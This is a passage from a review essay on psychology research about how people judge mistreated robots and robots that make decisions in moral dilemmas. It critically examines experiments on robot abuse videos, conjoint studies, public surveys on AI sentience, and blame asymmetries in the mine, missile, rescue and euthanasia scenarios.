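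Bartneck and Keijsers suggest other reasons why people may be less willing to accept a robot fighting back than a human. People may want to protect robots from harm without granting them a right of self-defence, they may expect robots to be less emotional than humans, or a robot attacking people may remind them of stories in which machines enslave their makers. Participants also rated the robot's blows 1.08 points more abusive than the human's, and in a mediation analysis, holding this rating constant shrank the gap in acceptability from 0.74 points to 0.19. This doesn't explain much, since calling a blow "abusive" is nearly the same as calling it "unacceptable".

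Bartneck and Keijsers think the equal ratings of the abuse are more likely due to anthropomorphism than to a general condemnation of abuse, whoever the victim. They argue that if people condemned all abuse, they would also have rated the human's and the robot's retaliation alike, and they did not. But in the retaliation clips the robot attacks humans. A person can condemn bullying in general, even of machines, and still think worse of a robot that hits a human than of a human who does.

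### Boston Dynamics tests its robots

Corridor Digital was imitating videos that Boston Dynamics published in 2015, in which employees kick the company's dog-like robot, Spot, and push Atlas with a hockey stick to show how well the robots keep their balance. Many viewers were outraged. The animal-rights organisation PETA commented that it is "far better to kick a four-legged robot than a real dog" but that most reasonable people dislike even the idea of such violence.

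Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, used the company's own videos to study how ordinary viewers judge these tests. They recruited 160 people through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and showed each person one of five videos. In four of them, Spot or Atlas either demonstrated its abilities or tried to do something while a human hit or obstructed it. The fifth showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner at work.

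The 65 or so people who saw a human mistreat a robot rated his behaviour on the same scale as in the avatar experiment, from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right). The average was 3.13 for Atlas and 3.91 for Spot. The difference was barely significant (p = .048), and was no longer significant when Küster and colleagues accounted for participants' gender (p = .060). Spot's average is close to the midpoint of 4, so on the whole those who saw Spot didn't condemn the kicks. Atlas's average is clearly below the midpoint, by about three standard errors based on the published figures.

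Viewers of the Corridor Digital clips seem to have judged the treatment of Atlas more harshly, at 2.53, although the scales are too different for an exact comparison. That would make sense if people care about the attacker's motive, since an engineer who pushes a robot to test its balance has a respectable reason that a gang tormenting one for fun lacks.

Küster and colleagues also asked whether the robot should be treated with compassion and fairness, and whether it deserved protection from harm. Participants gave the human-like robot, Atlas, higher ratings when it was harmed than when it was not (p = .002), but harm made no significant difference for Spot. Atlas got higher ratings than Spot only when the robots were harmed (p = .006).

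Judgments of the robots' minds followed a different pattern. Participants thought Spot was more conscious than Atlas when neither robot was harmed, apparently because Spot's video showed it opening a door. Küster and colleagues conclude that an unexpected ability may be a stronger sign of mind than a human shape. They did not find a "harm-made mind", in which people attribute more mind to something because they see it harmed. Harm had no significant overall effect on perceived mind, and Spot seemed less conscious in the video where it was kicked. The kicks may not have caused this, because Spot doesn't open a door in that video.

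In the videos of mistreatment, participants saw no more consciousness in Atlas than in Spot (p = .854), but they thought Atlas deserved more protection. Küster and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that people's moral concern for a robot is partly separate from how conscious they think it is. The result is suggestive, but each robot appeared in only one such video, seen by about 32 people. Perhaps people felt for Atlas because a man kept spoiling its work, and would have felt the same for Spot in that situation.

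### Does more human-like always mean more concern?

In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three robots to see whether concern rises steadily with human likeness. According to the uncanny valley hypothesis, people like robots more as they look more human, until they look almost but not quite human and become creepy. Concern might dip at that point too, if creepiness makes people less inclined to protect a robot.

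The 201 participants, again from Prolific, each watched one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In the first, a person breaks the legs off a six-legged "spider" robot. In the second, people kick and push a two-legged robot until it falls. In the third, people hit, shove and taunt a humanoid robot made by Unitree. Software tracked participants' faces through their webcams and counted brief expressions of anger. Afterwards, participants reported their own anger and guilt.

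| Robot | Perceived humanness | Reported anger | Reported guilt | Angry expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Two-legged robot | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

Participants were angrier about the two-legged robot and the humanoid than about the spider, but no angrier about the humanoid than about the two-legged robot. They also saw these two as about equally human. The only reliable difference in guilt was that the two-legged robot aroused more than the spider. Yang and colleagues write that the humanoid also aroused significantly more guilt than the spider, but their confidence interval for that difference includes zero.

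They describe an "inverted uncanny valley", in which the creepiest robot provokes the most anger. The two-legged robot gave people the strongest spine-tingling feelings, and its viewers showed the most angry expressions. But it was not significantly eerier than the humanoid, and reported anger did not differ significantly between the two. The evidence for the idea is therefore mainly the expressions. Angry expressions averaged 0.16 across all participants, with a standard deviation of 0.89, so most people probably showed none, and a few expressive faces could have produced the two-legged robot's higher result.

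Viewers were least angry about the attack on the spider, even though it suffered the worst damage, which suggests that they weren't reacting only to the amount of damage. But the attackers also behaved differently. The spider's attacker worked methodically, and several viewers assumed he was testing whether the robot could walk on shorter legs, while the attackers in the other two videos behaved like bullies. Without a video of somebody taunting the spider or calmly dismantling the humanoid, nobody can tell how much of the anger was due to the robot's shape.

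Participants' written answers also suggest that concern about the attacker played a part. Those who had seen the spider robot mostly discussed property and whether a machine can feel, and one said that "property law" already protects robots. Those who had seen the humanoid robot wrote more about cruelty and about what someone who treats a robot badly might do to people. Some of them compared the attack to torturing an animal, while others insisted that a machine deserves no more protection than a toaster. Yang and colleagues call this robot humanoid when they describe their method but "four-legged" when they discuss the answers. "Humanoid" is probably correct, since the robot is evidently Unitree's G1.

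A later paper, *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), adds the participants' own moral outlook. It draws on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgment everywhere builds on concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers gave each participant a "progressivism" score by subtracting the weight placed on loyalty, authority and purity from the weight placed on care and fairness, then split the sample at the median. The sample size, average age, age spread and figures for men and women all match the 2025 paper, so these seem to be the same 201 people. If so, the 2026 results on anger don't independently confirm the earlier ones.

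The robot's type affected anger and how willing people were to converse with the robot or befriend it. Progressivism affected only how willing they were to be physically near it (5.97 for the more progressive half, 5.46 for the other). The two did not interact significantly. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a robot's human likeness determines whether people extend moral consideration to it, while their moral outlook shapes how they reason about it. The claim about human likeness is too strong, because some people felt bad for the spider, and about 60% of the less progressive participants who saw one of the other two robots opposed legal protection. The claim about moral outlook rests on the researchers' reading of the written answers, in which less progressive participants judged the attackers' decency and more progressive ones thought about robots that might one day be sentient.

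### Which features matter when people must choose

A robot that looks human usually also moves like a person and may talk, so a video can't show which of these features viewers respond to. Conjoint experiments, which marketing researchers use to learn what people value in a product, solve this problem by describing imaginary items whose features vary at random.

In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) applied the method to 11 features of "artificial beings", which they defined broadly enough to include robots, computer programs and virtual copies of human brains. Participants saw two descriptions side by side and chose which being it would be more morally wrong to harm. For example, one being might have a human-like body, express no emotions and cooperate with humans to a great extent, while the other had no body, expressed emotions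 somewhat and did not cooperate at all. To keep the task manageable, each participant saw only seven of the features, picked at random. The 1,163 participants, all from the United States, made 13 choices each, for a total of 30,238 descriptions.

Because the features vary independently, beings with human-like bodies are on average no more emotional or cooperative than the rest. Ladak and colleagues can therefore estimate a feature's effect by comparing how often participants chose beings with and without it. Participants chose beings with a human-like body 15.9 percentage points more often than beings with no body. Since they had to choose one being from every pair, the rates were roughly 58% and 42%.

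| Feature | Effect on being chosen as more wrong to harm (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body, compared with none | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Serves as a companion, compared with other purposes | 8.2 to 11.5 |
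| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence to a great extent, compared with somewhat | 8.4 |

Unless the table states otherwise, the effects compare "to a great extent" with "not at all". Intelligence comes last in the table, but its effect covers a narrower range, so it can't be ranked directly against the others. Ladak and colleagues left out its lowest level because a being without any intelligence could hardly do the other things on the list. A human-like body comes fifth, but they put it in the same middle group as emotion recognition and cooperation.

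Compared with having no body, a robot-like body raised the figure by 6.6 points, perhaps because it is easier to imagine hurting something physical. A human-like body raised it by a further 9.3 points. Ladak and colleagues doubt that participants were simply inferring a mind from the body, since the descriptions often included better evidence of mind, such as emotional expression. They think people may favour whatever looks like themselves. This is plausible, but the descriptions never said whether the being could feel, so participants could have taken a human-like body as a hint that it did.

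Ladak and colleagues think four of the five strongest features show that a machine can behave well toward people. They suggest that humans find AI threatening and grant it moral consideration only if it means well. Cooperation and moral judgment fit this explanation, but emotional expression fits it less well, because a machine can also express rage. People may value emotional expression mainly because it suggests that the machine has experiences and can be hurt, which is the older explanation.

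The method ranks the features but doesn't show that anyone thinks it wrong to harm a machine. A participant who considers all such harm trivial still has to pick one being from each pair, and her choices count as much as anyone's. The participants also read the phrase "human-like physical body" without seeing one. A human shape might influence people more in a video than in a written list, or it might matter less once they see what the robot does.

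### Stories about a robot called Ray

Banks instead let people make up the mistreatment themselves. Each participant in the 2021 study watched a video of a robot with a woman's face, a six-legged spider robot, or a stationary one-eyed robot. All three introduced themselves as Ray, in the same words and the same woman's voice. Participants then wrote short stories about a human treating Ray in a given way, such as with care, harm, loyalty, or betrayal.

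People easily invented such scenes. In the stories about harm, Banks counted 131 mentions of physical attack, 54 of verbal attack and 51 of treating Ray as an object. Humans kicked Ray, called it a "can opener" or sold its parts for scrap. In the stories about care, humans chatted with Ray, asked how it was doing and protected its mechanisms. Banks concludes that much depends on whether the humans in the story uphold or blur the boundary between people and machines.

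Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, reexamined these stories, 1,395 of them by 465 people, to see whether the robot's shape made a difference. The earlier paper reports 442 participants. Banks found that 36 forms of perceived patiency were largely alike across the three robots, with two exceptions. In stories about the spider, humans more often gave up resources to the robot, perhaps because the writers wanted to keep their distance from a spider. In stories about the robot with the human face, humans more often designed robots to be free. With 36 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two such differences.

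This seems to conflict with the videos, in which a spider robot aroused the least anger. But Banks's spider spoke fluently and told viewers that it went out into the world looking for special and interesting things. Speech may have made all three robots seem human enough for their shape to matter little. The instructions also asked for a story in which someone harms Ray or cares for it, so everyone had to treat the robot as something that could be harmed or cared for, whatever they believed about it. The stories show what people can imagine happening to a robot, but they are weak evidence of how much people would mind if it happened.

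In a separate online experiment, Banks had people react to a robot that humans treated morally or immorally. The more moral agency participants saw in the robot, the more moral patiency they saw in it, whether the treatment was good or bad. Moral typecasting predicts the reverse, since someone in the agent's role should seem less like a patient.

A correlation of this kind doesn't rule out typecasting, because people who generally see more of a mind in robots will rate both agency and patiency higher. The conjoint experiment avoids this problem because it randomly varied which beings were described as acting on moral judgments. That feature is about as close to moral agency as a description can come, and it increased how wrong it seemed to harm a being more than any other feature did. But the descriptions concern what a machine is generally like, while typecasting is mainly about the roles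 in a particular event. People could think a robot deserves more protection because it has a conscience and still sympathize with it less when it hits someone, as perhaps happened with the Atlas that fought back.

### What surveys of the public ask

The experiments compare robots or victims with one another. Researchers need representative surveys to learn how many people have any moral concern for machines, and these are mostly about AI in general. The longest-running is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, which the research organisation Sentience Institute began in 2021.

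*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports one wave of this survey from 2021 and two from 2023, with a total of 3,500 American adults. Moral concern for the well-being of AI rose between the two years, and about one in five adults thought that some AI was already sentient. According to the summary *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, people also came to attribute more mind to AI and to expect more harm from it, and the median respondent in 2023 thought sentient AI was five years away. ChatGPT came out between the 2021 and 2023 waves and may have contributed to these changes, but other events in that period may have too.

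People who believe that some AI is sentient may not think the systems they use are. In a 2025 study of 26 entities, Ladak and colleagues found that people rated ChatGPT no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock. Respondents asked about "some AI" may be thinking of a secret laboratory project or a robot in the news.

Survey results also depend on who answers. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compared a representative sample from 2024 with one from Prolific. The Prolific users were more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI, but expressed less moral concern for it. Most recent experiments on mistreated robots recruited participants from Prolific, so they may underestimate the general public's concern. This bias is less of a problem for comparisons within an experiment, such as between a human-like body and no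 body, because the same kind of people judged both.

The most recent survey figures, which are about rights, come from The Lion's *Poll* (2026), a news report on a survey of 2,585 people that the firm Noble Predictive Insights conducted in early June 2026. Among registered voters, 77% said that AI should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans, 11% said that advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and about 12% were not sure. Support for eligibility was 11% among both Republicans and Democrats, and 21% among people under 30.

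People who gave these answers may still have a good deal of moral concern for robots. They were choosing between a tool and a legal person, and someone who would be angry to see a man torment a robot may still regard it as a tool. The question also doesn't mention feelings. Ladak, Harris and Anthis cite earlier surveys in which many people somewhat supported protecting AI from cruel treatment and legal rights for *sentient* AI. A voter could agree with both and still answer "tool" in 2026 if she thinks no machine will ever feel anything.

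## Moral dilemmas in which the robot decides

When Atlas hit back in the Corridor Digital clips, viewers judged its blows more harshly than a human's, but the clips were not made to compare the two. Researchers who want that comparison mostly use moral dilemmas, in which somebody comes to harm whatever the agent does. All participants get the same dilemma, but some read that a human made the decision and others that a robot did. If the two groups judge the same decision differently, there is a human-robot asymmetry.

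### The runaway train

Malle and colleagues made the first such comparison in 2015. They set the runaway train dilemma in a coal mine, where either a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is checking the rails when a train carrying miners loses its brakes and steering. If the train stays on course, it will hit a wall and kill everyone aboard. The repairman or robot can switch it to a side rail, where it will slow down but kill one miner who can't hear it coming.

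Malle and colleagues asked separate questions about permissibility, wrongness and blame. To judge wrongness or blame, participants had to know what the agent decided, so some read that it switched the train and others read that it did not. Participants rated blame on a slider from none at all to the most possible.

Malle and colleagues (2015) reported that people expected a robot more strongly than a human to sacrifice one person for many, and that they blamed it more than a human when it did not. The finding about blame has held up better than the one about expectations. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) reexamined the answers of 127 people from the 2015 study and found that 73.5% thought the switch was permissible for the robot and 65.4% for the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .36). They also mention unpublished replications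 in which people applied the same norm to both.

Judgments of wrongness showed a more striking asymmetry at first, but none of three later experiments found a reliable one. Scheutz and Malle's *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* reports that in the second 2015 experiment, 49% of participants thought it wrong of the human to switch the train, and 15% thought it wrong of him not to. For the robot, the figures were 13% and 30%. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* reports the three later experiments, published in 2016, which had 1,997 participants in total.

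The table shows the average blame, on a scale from 0 to 100, that participants assigned in different versions of the coal-mine story.

| Version | Human acts | Human holds back | Robot acts | Robot holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| United States, 2016, first experiment | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| United States, 2016, third experiment, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
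| United States, 2016, third experiment, with drawing | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Japan, 2021 | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Japan and United States, 2021 | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

Participants always blamed the human more for acting than for not acting. The robot got more blame for not acting in only two of the six rows, although Malle and Scheutz describe its results as the reverse of the human's. In every row, the robot got more blame than the human for not acting, by between 4 and 17 points.

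The table does not include the second 2016 experiment, which was the largest of the three, with 941 people. Its participants blamed every agent more for acting than for not acting, the human by 18.1 points and a mechanical-looking robot by 13.4. Malle and Scheutz report this as a failure to replicate the asymmetry.

Even the successful experiments are not decisive individually. For the text-only version in the third experiment, Malle and Scheutz give a p-value of .031, but this is the one-sided value for their test statistic, and the usual two-sided value is about .06. The p-value is .08 for the version with a drawing and .06 for the first Japanese experiment. The case for the asymmetry depends on many such results taken together. Komatsu and colleagues cite a series of studies with over 3,000 American participants in which the average effect was d = 0.25, which is small but unlikely to be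 zero.

### People who decline to judge a machine

In the first 2016 experiment, 35.5% of participants rejected blaming an artificial agent. People who reject such blame typically explained that a robot has no moral capacities or only follows its program, or they blamed the programmers instead. Only 16.9% objected to calling the machine's decision morally wrong. Malle and Scheutz think the two figures differ because wrongness is more a judgment of the act and blame more a judgment of the agent.

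Many of the objectors set the blame slider to zero. This lowers the robot's average and can make people look lenient toward robots when they have declined to answer. If all of the objectors chose zero, the remaining participants must have given the mechanical robot about 37 points for switching the train and 49 for holding back, rather than the 24 and 31 in the table. Compared with the human, the robot would then get about 11 points less blame for acting and 21 points more for holding back. Komatsu and colleagues removed the objectors before calculating their averages, which probably explains why the robot in the last two rows gets about as much blame as the human for acting.

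There are good reasons to exclude people who reject the premise of a question, but doing so makes the robot and human groups harder to compare. Hardly anyone objects to blaming a human repairman, so the exclusions mostly affect the group judging the robot. Participants also decide whether to object after learning what the robot did. In the second 2016 experiment, 27.6% objected to blaming an agent that did not act and 22.0% to blaming one that did. If the people who object would otherwise have been lenient, removing more of them from one group raises that group's average blame. This could exaggerate the asymmetry but can't have created it, because Malle and Scheutz found much the same asymmetry with and without the objectors in the first and third experiments.

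### The same mine in Japan

Komatsu and colleagues expected Japanese and American participants to differ in their judgments about norms, which vary between cultures, but to agree about blame. Japanese people tend to keep the same relationships throughout their lives, which may make sacrificing somebody seem worse, but this would not apply to a robot's decision. Blame depends more on working out what caused an outcome and what the agent had in mind, which people seem to do in similar ways everywhere.

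Their first experiment had 503 usable participants, all in Japan. The second ran in Japan and the United States at the same time, with 712 Japanese and 422 American participants in the final analysis. In this version, the agent can stop the train by opening a chute, but a miner working there will fall through it and die. Japanese participants more often thought this permissible for the robot (50.6%) than for the human (39.7%), while Americans thought it permissible about as often for the robot (54.8%) as for the human (56.8%). Fewer Japanese participants (18.7%) than Americans (25.1%) rejected the robot as a target of moral judgment.

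In both countries, participants blamed the robot more than the human for leaving the chute closed, and the size of this difference did not vary significantly between countries. Komatsu and colleagues take this as support for their prediction about blame, but the effect was larger in Japan (d = 0.42) than in the United States (d = 0.24), where it was not significant on its own. The Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21, and the Americans were online workers with an average age of almost 37, so age and occupation could have created or hidden a difference between the countries.

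The asymmetry was clearest among people who had said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent left it closed. In both countries, they blamed the robot just under 17 points more than the human. Komatsu and colleagues say these participants saw leaving it closed as violating a norm. That goes a little too far, since someone can think an action is permissible without thinking it is required.

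Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people excuse a human, but not a robot, for letting four miners die because they can easily imagine what it is like for a human to face such a decision and shrink from killing someone. They find this harder to imagine for a robot and so have less reason to excuse it. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) offer another possible explanation, which is that a robot that stands idle in an emergency may make people wonder why anyone gave it the job.

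### How the wording can remove the difference

In the original coal mine dilemma, the single miner's death is a side effect, since the train would slow down on the side rail even if he weren't there. Scheutz and Malle changed the story so that the train slows down *because* it hits him, which makes his death the means of saving the other four. Among 199 participants, 36% thought it wrong to direct the train at him and 16% thought it wrong not to, with no difference between human and robot agents. Blame averaged 41.6 for acting and 21.5 for not acting, again regardless of the agent.

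Scheutz and Malle suggest that people apply the same standard to humans and robots when someone is killed as a means. Their wording offers a simpler explanation. The agent in the new story decides whether to "direct the train toward the single miner". In the first 2016 experiment, half of the participants read the same phrase in the side-effect version, where it eliminated the asymmetry in blame. In both studies, the phrase may have drawn attention to the victim, so that people thought less about whether a human or a robot was at the switch.

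The sample also had only about 50 people in each group, too few to reliably detect a nine-point gap in blame ratings if the ratings varied as much as they did in Komatsu and colleagues' experiments.

### A missile strike

People go easier on a human who holds back in the coal mine dilemma, but they are harder on him in a military one. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, borrows the plot of a film in which commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists planning a suicide bombing, but the strike could also kill a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

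In the first of three studies, with 720 participants, 51% of those who read about the drone and 29% of those who read about the AI denied that it could be a moral agent, and the researchers excluded them. The remaining participants blamed the pilot more than the machines for cancelling the strike and less for launching it (d = 0.22). A second study of 549 people, in which the AI was the only machine, found the same pattern (d = 0.26).

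These people wanted the same decision from the machine as from the pilot. In the second and third studies, they said what the agent ought to do before they learned what it did. About 83% said the pilot should launch the missile, 83% said the AI should, and 80% said the drone should. The difference in blame must therefore have another source, which Malle and colleagues think is the chain of command. People see the pilot as someone under orders, which gives him an excuse for launching and makes cancelling worse. A machine seems more detached from the hierarchy, so its commanders' approval counts for less.

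The third study tested this explanation. When the commanders gave the pilot full authority to decide, participants blamed him 8.5 points more for cancelling than for launching, compared with over 20 points for an ordinary pilot. When the researchers called the drone "autonomous" only once, the difference between drone and pilot was no longer significant. Both results fit the explanation, but the evidence is tentative. The effect of the pilot's authority had a p-value of .07, and a non-significant difference doesn't show that people blamed the pilot and drone equally.

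### A rescue at sea

In both the mine and the missile stories, the agent can do nothing, or at least call something off. An agent that holds back both refuses to kill and remains passive, so it is unclear whether people are judging the refusal or the passivity. Sundvall and colleagues wrote a dilemma without the option of holding back. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, everyone falls into the cold water, and they drift apart. A human or robot lifeguard has time to reach the two drunk people or the innocent fisherman, but not both.

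In the first study, with 216 Finnish participants, people approved of the robot's decision more when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the two drunks, even though this meant saving fewer people. The difference was 1.01 points on a seven-point scale. When a human made the decision, the choice made no significant difference to approval (0.31 points). The Finnish broadcaster Yleisradio then put the robot version on its website, where around 19,000 people answered. Saving the fisherman scored 6.32 for acceptability and saving the drunks 2.94. When the cause was a broken engine and nobody was drunk, saving two people scored 5.10 and saving one scored 4.93, so the number of people saved hardly seemed to matter.

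Visitors to the website chose whether to answer, and they all saw the questions in the same order. The seven other studies, with 3,752 participants in total, allow a more reliable comparison with human lifeguards. In three of them, Sundvall and colleagues varied who was drunk to separate the effect of guilt from the effect of the number of people. The table shows how much less acceptable participants found the rescue, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the lifeguard was a human-like robot (an android) rather than a human.

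| Decision | Participants | Drop in acceptability for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Saves one drunk, not two sober people | English-speaking | 0.69 |
| Saves one drunk, not two sober people | Czech | 0.76 |
| Saves two drunks, not one sober person | English-speaking | 0.06 |
| Saves two drunks, not one sober person | Czech | 0.40 |
| Saves one, not two, all equally drunk or sober | English-speaking | 0.49 |
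| Saves two, not one, all equally drunk or sober | English-speaking | 0.05 |

The robot lost the most acceptability when it left two innocent people to drown to save one drunk, a choice that cannot be justified by either guilt or numbers. When everyone was equally guilty or innocent, it lost acceptability only if it saved fewer people. Sundvall and colleagues pooled their own studies and found that people approved of a robot clearly less than of a human when it rescued the guilty party (g = −0.29), but not when it rescued the innocent one (g = −0.06). They conclude that people judge a robot more harshly than a human for a bad decision, but about equally for a good one.

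This summary fits their data, but it is easier to apply after the fact than before, because predicting where a robot will be judged more harshly than a human requires knowing which decision people will consider the worst. Sundvall and colleagues had predicted that people would find the android's decision less acceptable whenever it saved a guilty party, but the results from English-speaking participants only partly supported this. In their last study, they expected people to object most when the android saved a single drunk over two others. Instead, people objected most when it saved a single sober fisherman and left two sober boaters.

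Guilt mattered more than numbers for both kinds of lifeguard. It may have mattered even more for the robot, but that difference was significant in one version of the pooled analysis and not in another.

### An AI doctor

*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) describes eight experiments with 5,837 participants on decisions about dying patients, most of them unconscious. People approved less of withdrawing life support when an AI doctor decided on it than when a human doctor did. It made no difference whether the AI made the final decision or only gave a recommendation.

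The gap disappeared when the doctor decided to continue life support. It also disappeared when the doctor ended the life of a patient who had asked to die, for example by lethal injection. That is surprising, because people generally find it worse to kill a patient than to let one die. If they objected to machines having any part in a death, they should have objected at least as much to an AI that gives the injection as to one that lets the patient die.

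Laakasuo and colleagues point to the patient's autonomy. A patient who asks to die has made the decision, and the doctor carries it out. When a patient is unconscious, the doctor must decide, and people may be unwilling to leave that decision to a machine. Sundvall and colleagues describe earlier work that fits this idea, in which people judged a robot nurse more harshly than a human one for forcing medication on a patient, but not for refusing to do so. However, the injection and the withdrawal of life support differ in other ways, such as whether the patient is awake, so comparing them can't show whether autonomy explains the difference in people's judgments.

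Two further experiments indicated that people trusted the AI less partly because they thought it less competent and less able to explain its decisions. This would also explain the result for continued life support, because if an incompetent doctor wrongly keeps a patient alive, somebody can correct the mistake the next day.

### Why the dilemmas give different answers

In the missile studies, people wanted the same decision from robots and humans, and in the rescue at sea they wanted robots to put innocence before numbers. We therefore can't conclude from the coal mine that people want robots to count lives and humans to respect a rule against killing. A broader idea, that people blame robots more than humans for violating whichever norm matters most in the situation, fits both the mine and the rescue at sea. A robot that lets four miners die to spare one resembles a lifeguard that saves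 one swimmer and leaves two. But this idea doesn't fit the missile studies, where most participants thought the agent should launch, yet blamed the human more than the robot for failing to.

The excuses available to each agent may explain people's judgments more than the norms do. In the mine, people can sympathise with a repairman who can't bring himself to kill anyone. The lifeguard who chooses the wrong boat may get similar sympathy, since he has to decide in seconds and can't save everyone. But a pilot's position in the hierarchy counts against him when he cancels a strike his superiors approved. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies directly measured how much participants sympathised with the human.

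The studies also asked different questions. Komatsu and colleagues measured blame, while Sundvall and colleagues mostly measured approval or acceptability, and doubts about machines can make a robot look better on the first measure and worse on the second. Someone who thinks a robot can't be a moral agent may not blame it for leaving four people to die, but may still call its decision unacceptable because a robot shouldn't be deciding such things. Sundvall and colleagues cite research in which people considered robots less suitable than humans for making moral decisions of any kind. Such doubts can't fully explain the results for the rescue at sea, where people were as satisfied with the robot as with the human when it chose well. But they are a reason not to treat average blame and average approval as measures of the same attitude.

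### Whether a robot that looks human is judged like one

The phrase "state-of-the-art repair robot" doesn't specify what the robot looks like, so Malle and Scheutz added drawings to the story in their 2016 experiments. Some participants saw a mechanical robot and others a humanoid one, with the same text. A third group read about an AI with no robot body, and a fourth about a human. The drawings varied the appearance of the decision-maker, whereas the avatar experiment had varied the victim's.

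In the first experiment, participants blamed the mechanical robot 7.4 points more for holding back than for switching the train. They blamed the humanoid robot 10.3 points less for holding back, and they also blamed the human less for holding back. Results were similar in the third experiment but not in the second. Malle and Scheutz conclude that people treat a robot more like a human if it looks like one.

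Their evidence is that the mechanical robot differed significantly from the human while the humanoid one did not. That doesn't establish a difference between the two robots, and when Malle and Scheutz compared them directly in the first experiment, the difference was not significant (p = .11). The AI is also a problem for their claim, because people blamed it in the same pattern as the human although it had no human-like body. Malle and Scheutz suspect that people have no clear picture of an AI and fall back on their general sense of right and wrong. If so, a human pattern of blame is not good evidence that people see the agent as human-like.

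Komatsu and colleagues showed participants pictures of six robots and asked which one they had imagined while reading. Japanese participants chose machine-like robots more often than Americans did, but people's choices were unrelated to how much blame they gave. This is some evidence that a robot's appearance does not strongly influence blame.

Sundvall and colleagues also describe 2021 experiments in which Laakasuo's group used other versions of the runaway train dilemma. People rated decisions by a robot with human-like facial features as less moral than the same decisions by a human or by a robot without such features. The idea that people think worse of a nearly human robot's decisions, whatever they are, is called the moral uncanny valley.

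A humanoid robot can be judged both like a human, as in the 2016 result, and worse than one, as in the 2021 result, because the first concerns the difference between blame for acting and blame for holding back, while the second concerns the overall level of moral approval. If people blamed a humanoid robot ten points more than a human for every decision, the difference between its two decisions would be the same as the human's, but the robot would still be judged worse overall. The researchers also used different images. A simple drawing of a whole body may not be eerie in the way a nearly human face is, and participants in 2016 found the humanoid robot no less trustworthy, intelligent or likeable than the mechanical one.

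The rescue dilemma is harder to reconcile with the 2016 experiments. Sundvall and colleagues described a floating drone and an android, one of which could think independently while the other only followed its programming. The android was the independent thinker in a study of 186 people, and the drone was in the next study, which had 266.

| Robot | How people judged it for rescuing the drunks |
|---|---|
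| Drone that follows its programming | No more harshly than for rescuing the fisherman |
| Drone that thinks independently | More harshly |
| Android that follows its programming | More harshly |
| Android that thinks independently | More harshly |

A human body or a human-like mind was enough to make people object to the robot's choice, but they made no such distinction for a human lifeguard. Human-likeness seemed to bring judgments of the robot closer to those of a human in the mine, but moved them further away at sea. This difference might come from the wording or from using descriptions instead of drawings, but it is just as possible that neither effect is reliable. The table combines two studies with different participants, and a third study by Sundvall and colleagues, with 446 people and a single motorboater, found no significant difference between human, drone and android. The 2021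 result would lead one to expect people to rate every decision by a human-like robot as worse, but Sundvall and colleagues didn't find this either.

### How much mind people see in the decider

The original survey with Kismet suggested that people blame a machine more when they see more agency in it. The dilemma studies give this idea only mixed support. In the rescue dilemma, people held the drone's choice against it only when it could think for itself, which fits the idea. In the comparison between countries, however, Japanese participants gave robots more agency than Americans did (7.28 against 5.96 on a scale from 1 to 10) and more experience (3.45 against 2.17, on the same scale), yet assigned less blame overall. Komatsu and colleagues also found that the agency and experience ratings did not account for the differences between the countries in norms or in willingness to judge a robot.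 This is weak evidence against the link, because Japanese and American participants may use such scales differently.

Participants in the third 2016 experiment also attributed moderate agency and very little experience to robots, much as people once did to Kismet. Their answers were the same whichever drawing they had seen. But the questions were about robots in general, not the one in the story, so appearance may still affect perceived mind.

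Low perceived agency can also count against a machine. People see competence as part of agency, the capacity to plan and act, and they approved less of the AI doctor partly because they thought it less competent. The same doubts about agency that lead people to blame a robot less could therefore make them less willing to accept its decisions.

A robot's decision may change how much mind people see in it. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* found that people deny mind to robots that do harm, much as they see less agency in human wrongdoers. If harmful acts increase blame while reducing perceived agency, that would count against any simple link between agency and blame.

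It also complicates the interpretation of the dilemma studies, because Malle and Scheutz, like Komatsu and colleagues, asked about mental capacities after participants had judged the decision. A participant who then attributes little agency to a robot may have withheld blame because they already saw little agency in it, or may have come to see less because of what it did. The same difficulty arises with participants who refused to blame a machine. In the second 2016 experiment, more of them refused when the machine had let four miners die than when it had killed one. Perhaps the greater loss of life led them to deny it a mind, or perhaps a machine that does nothing looks less like it has made a decision.

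## How people behave toward real robots

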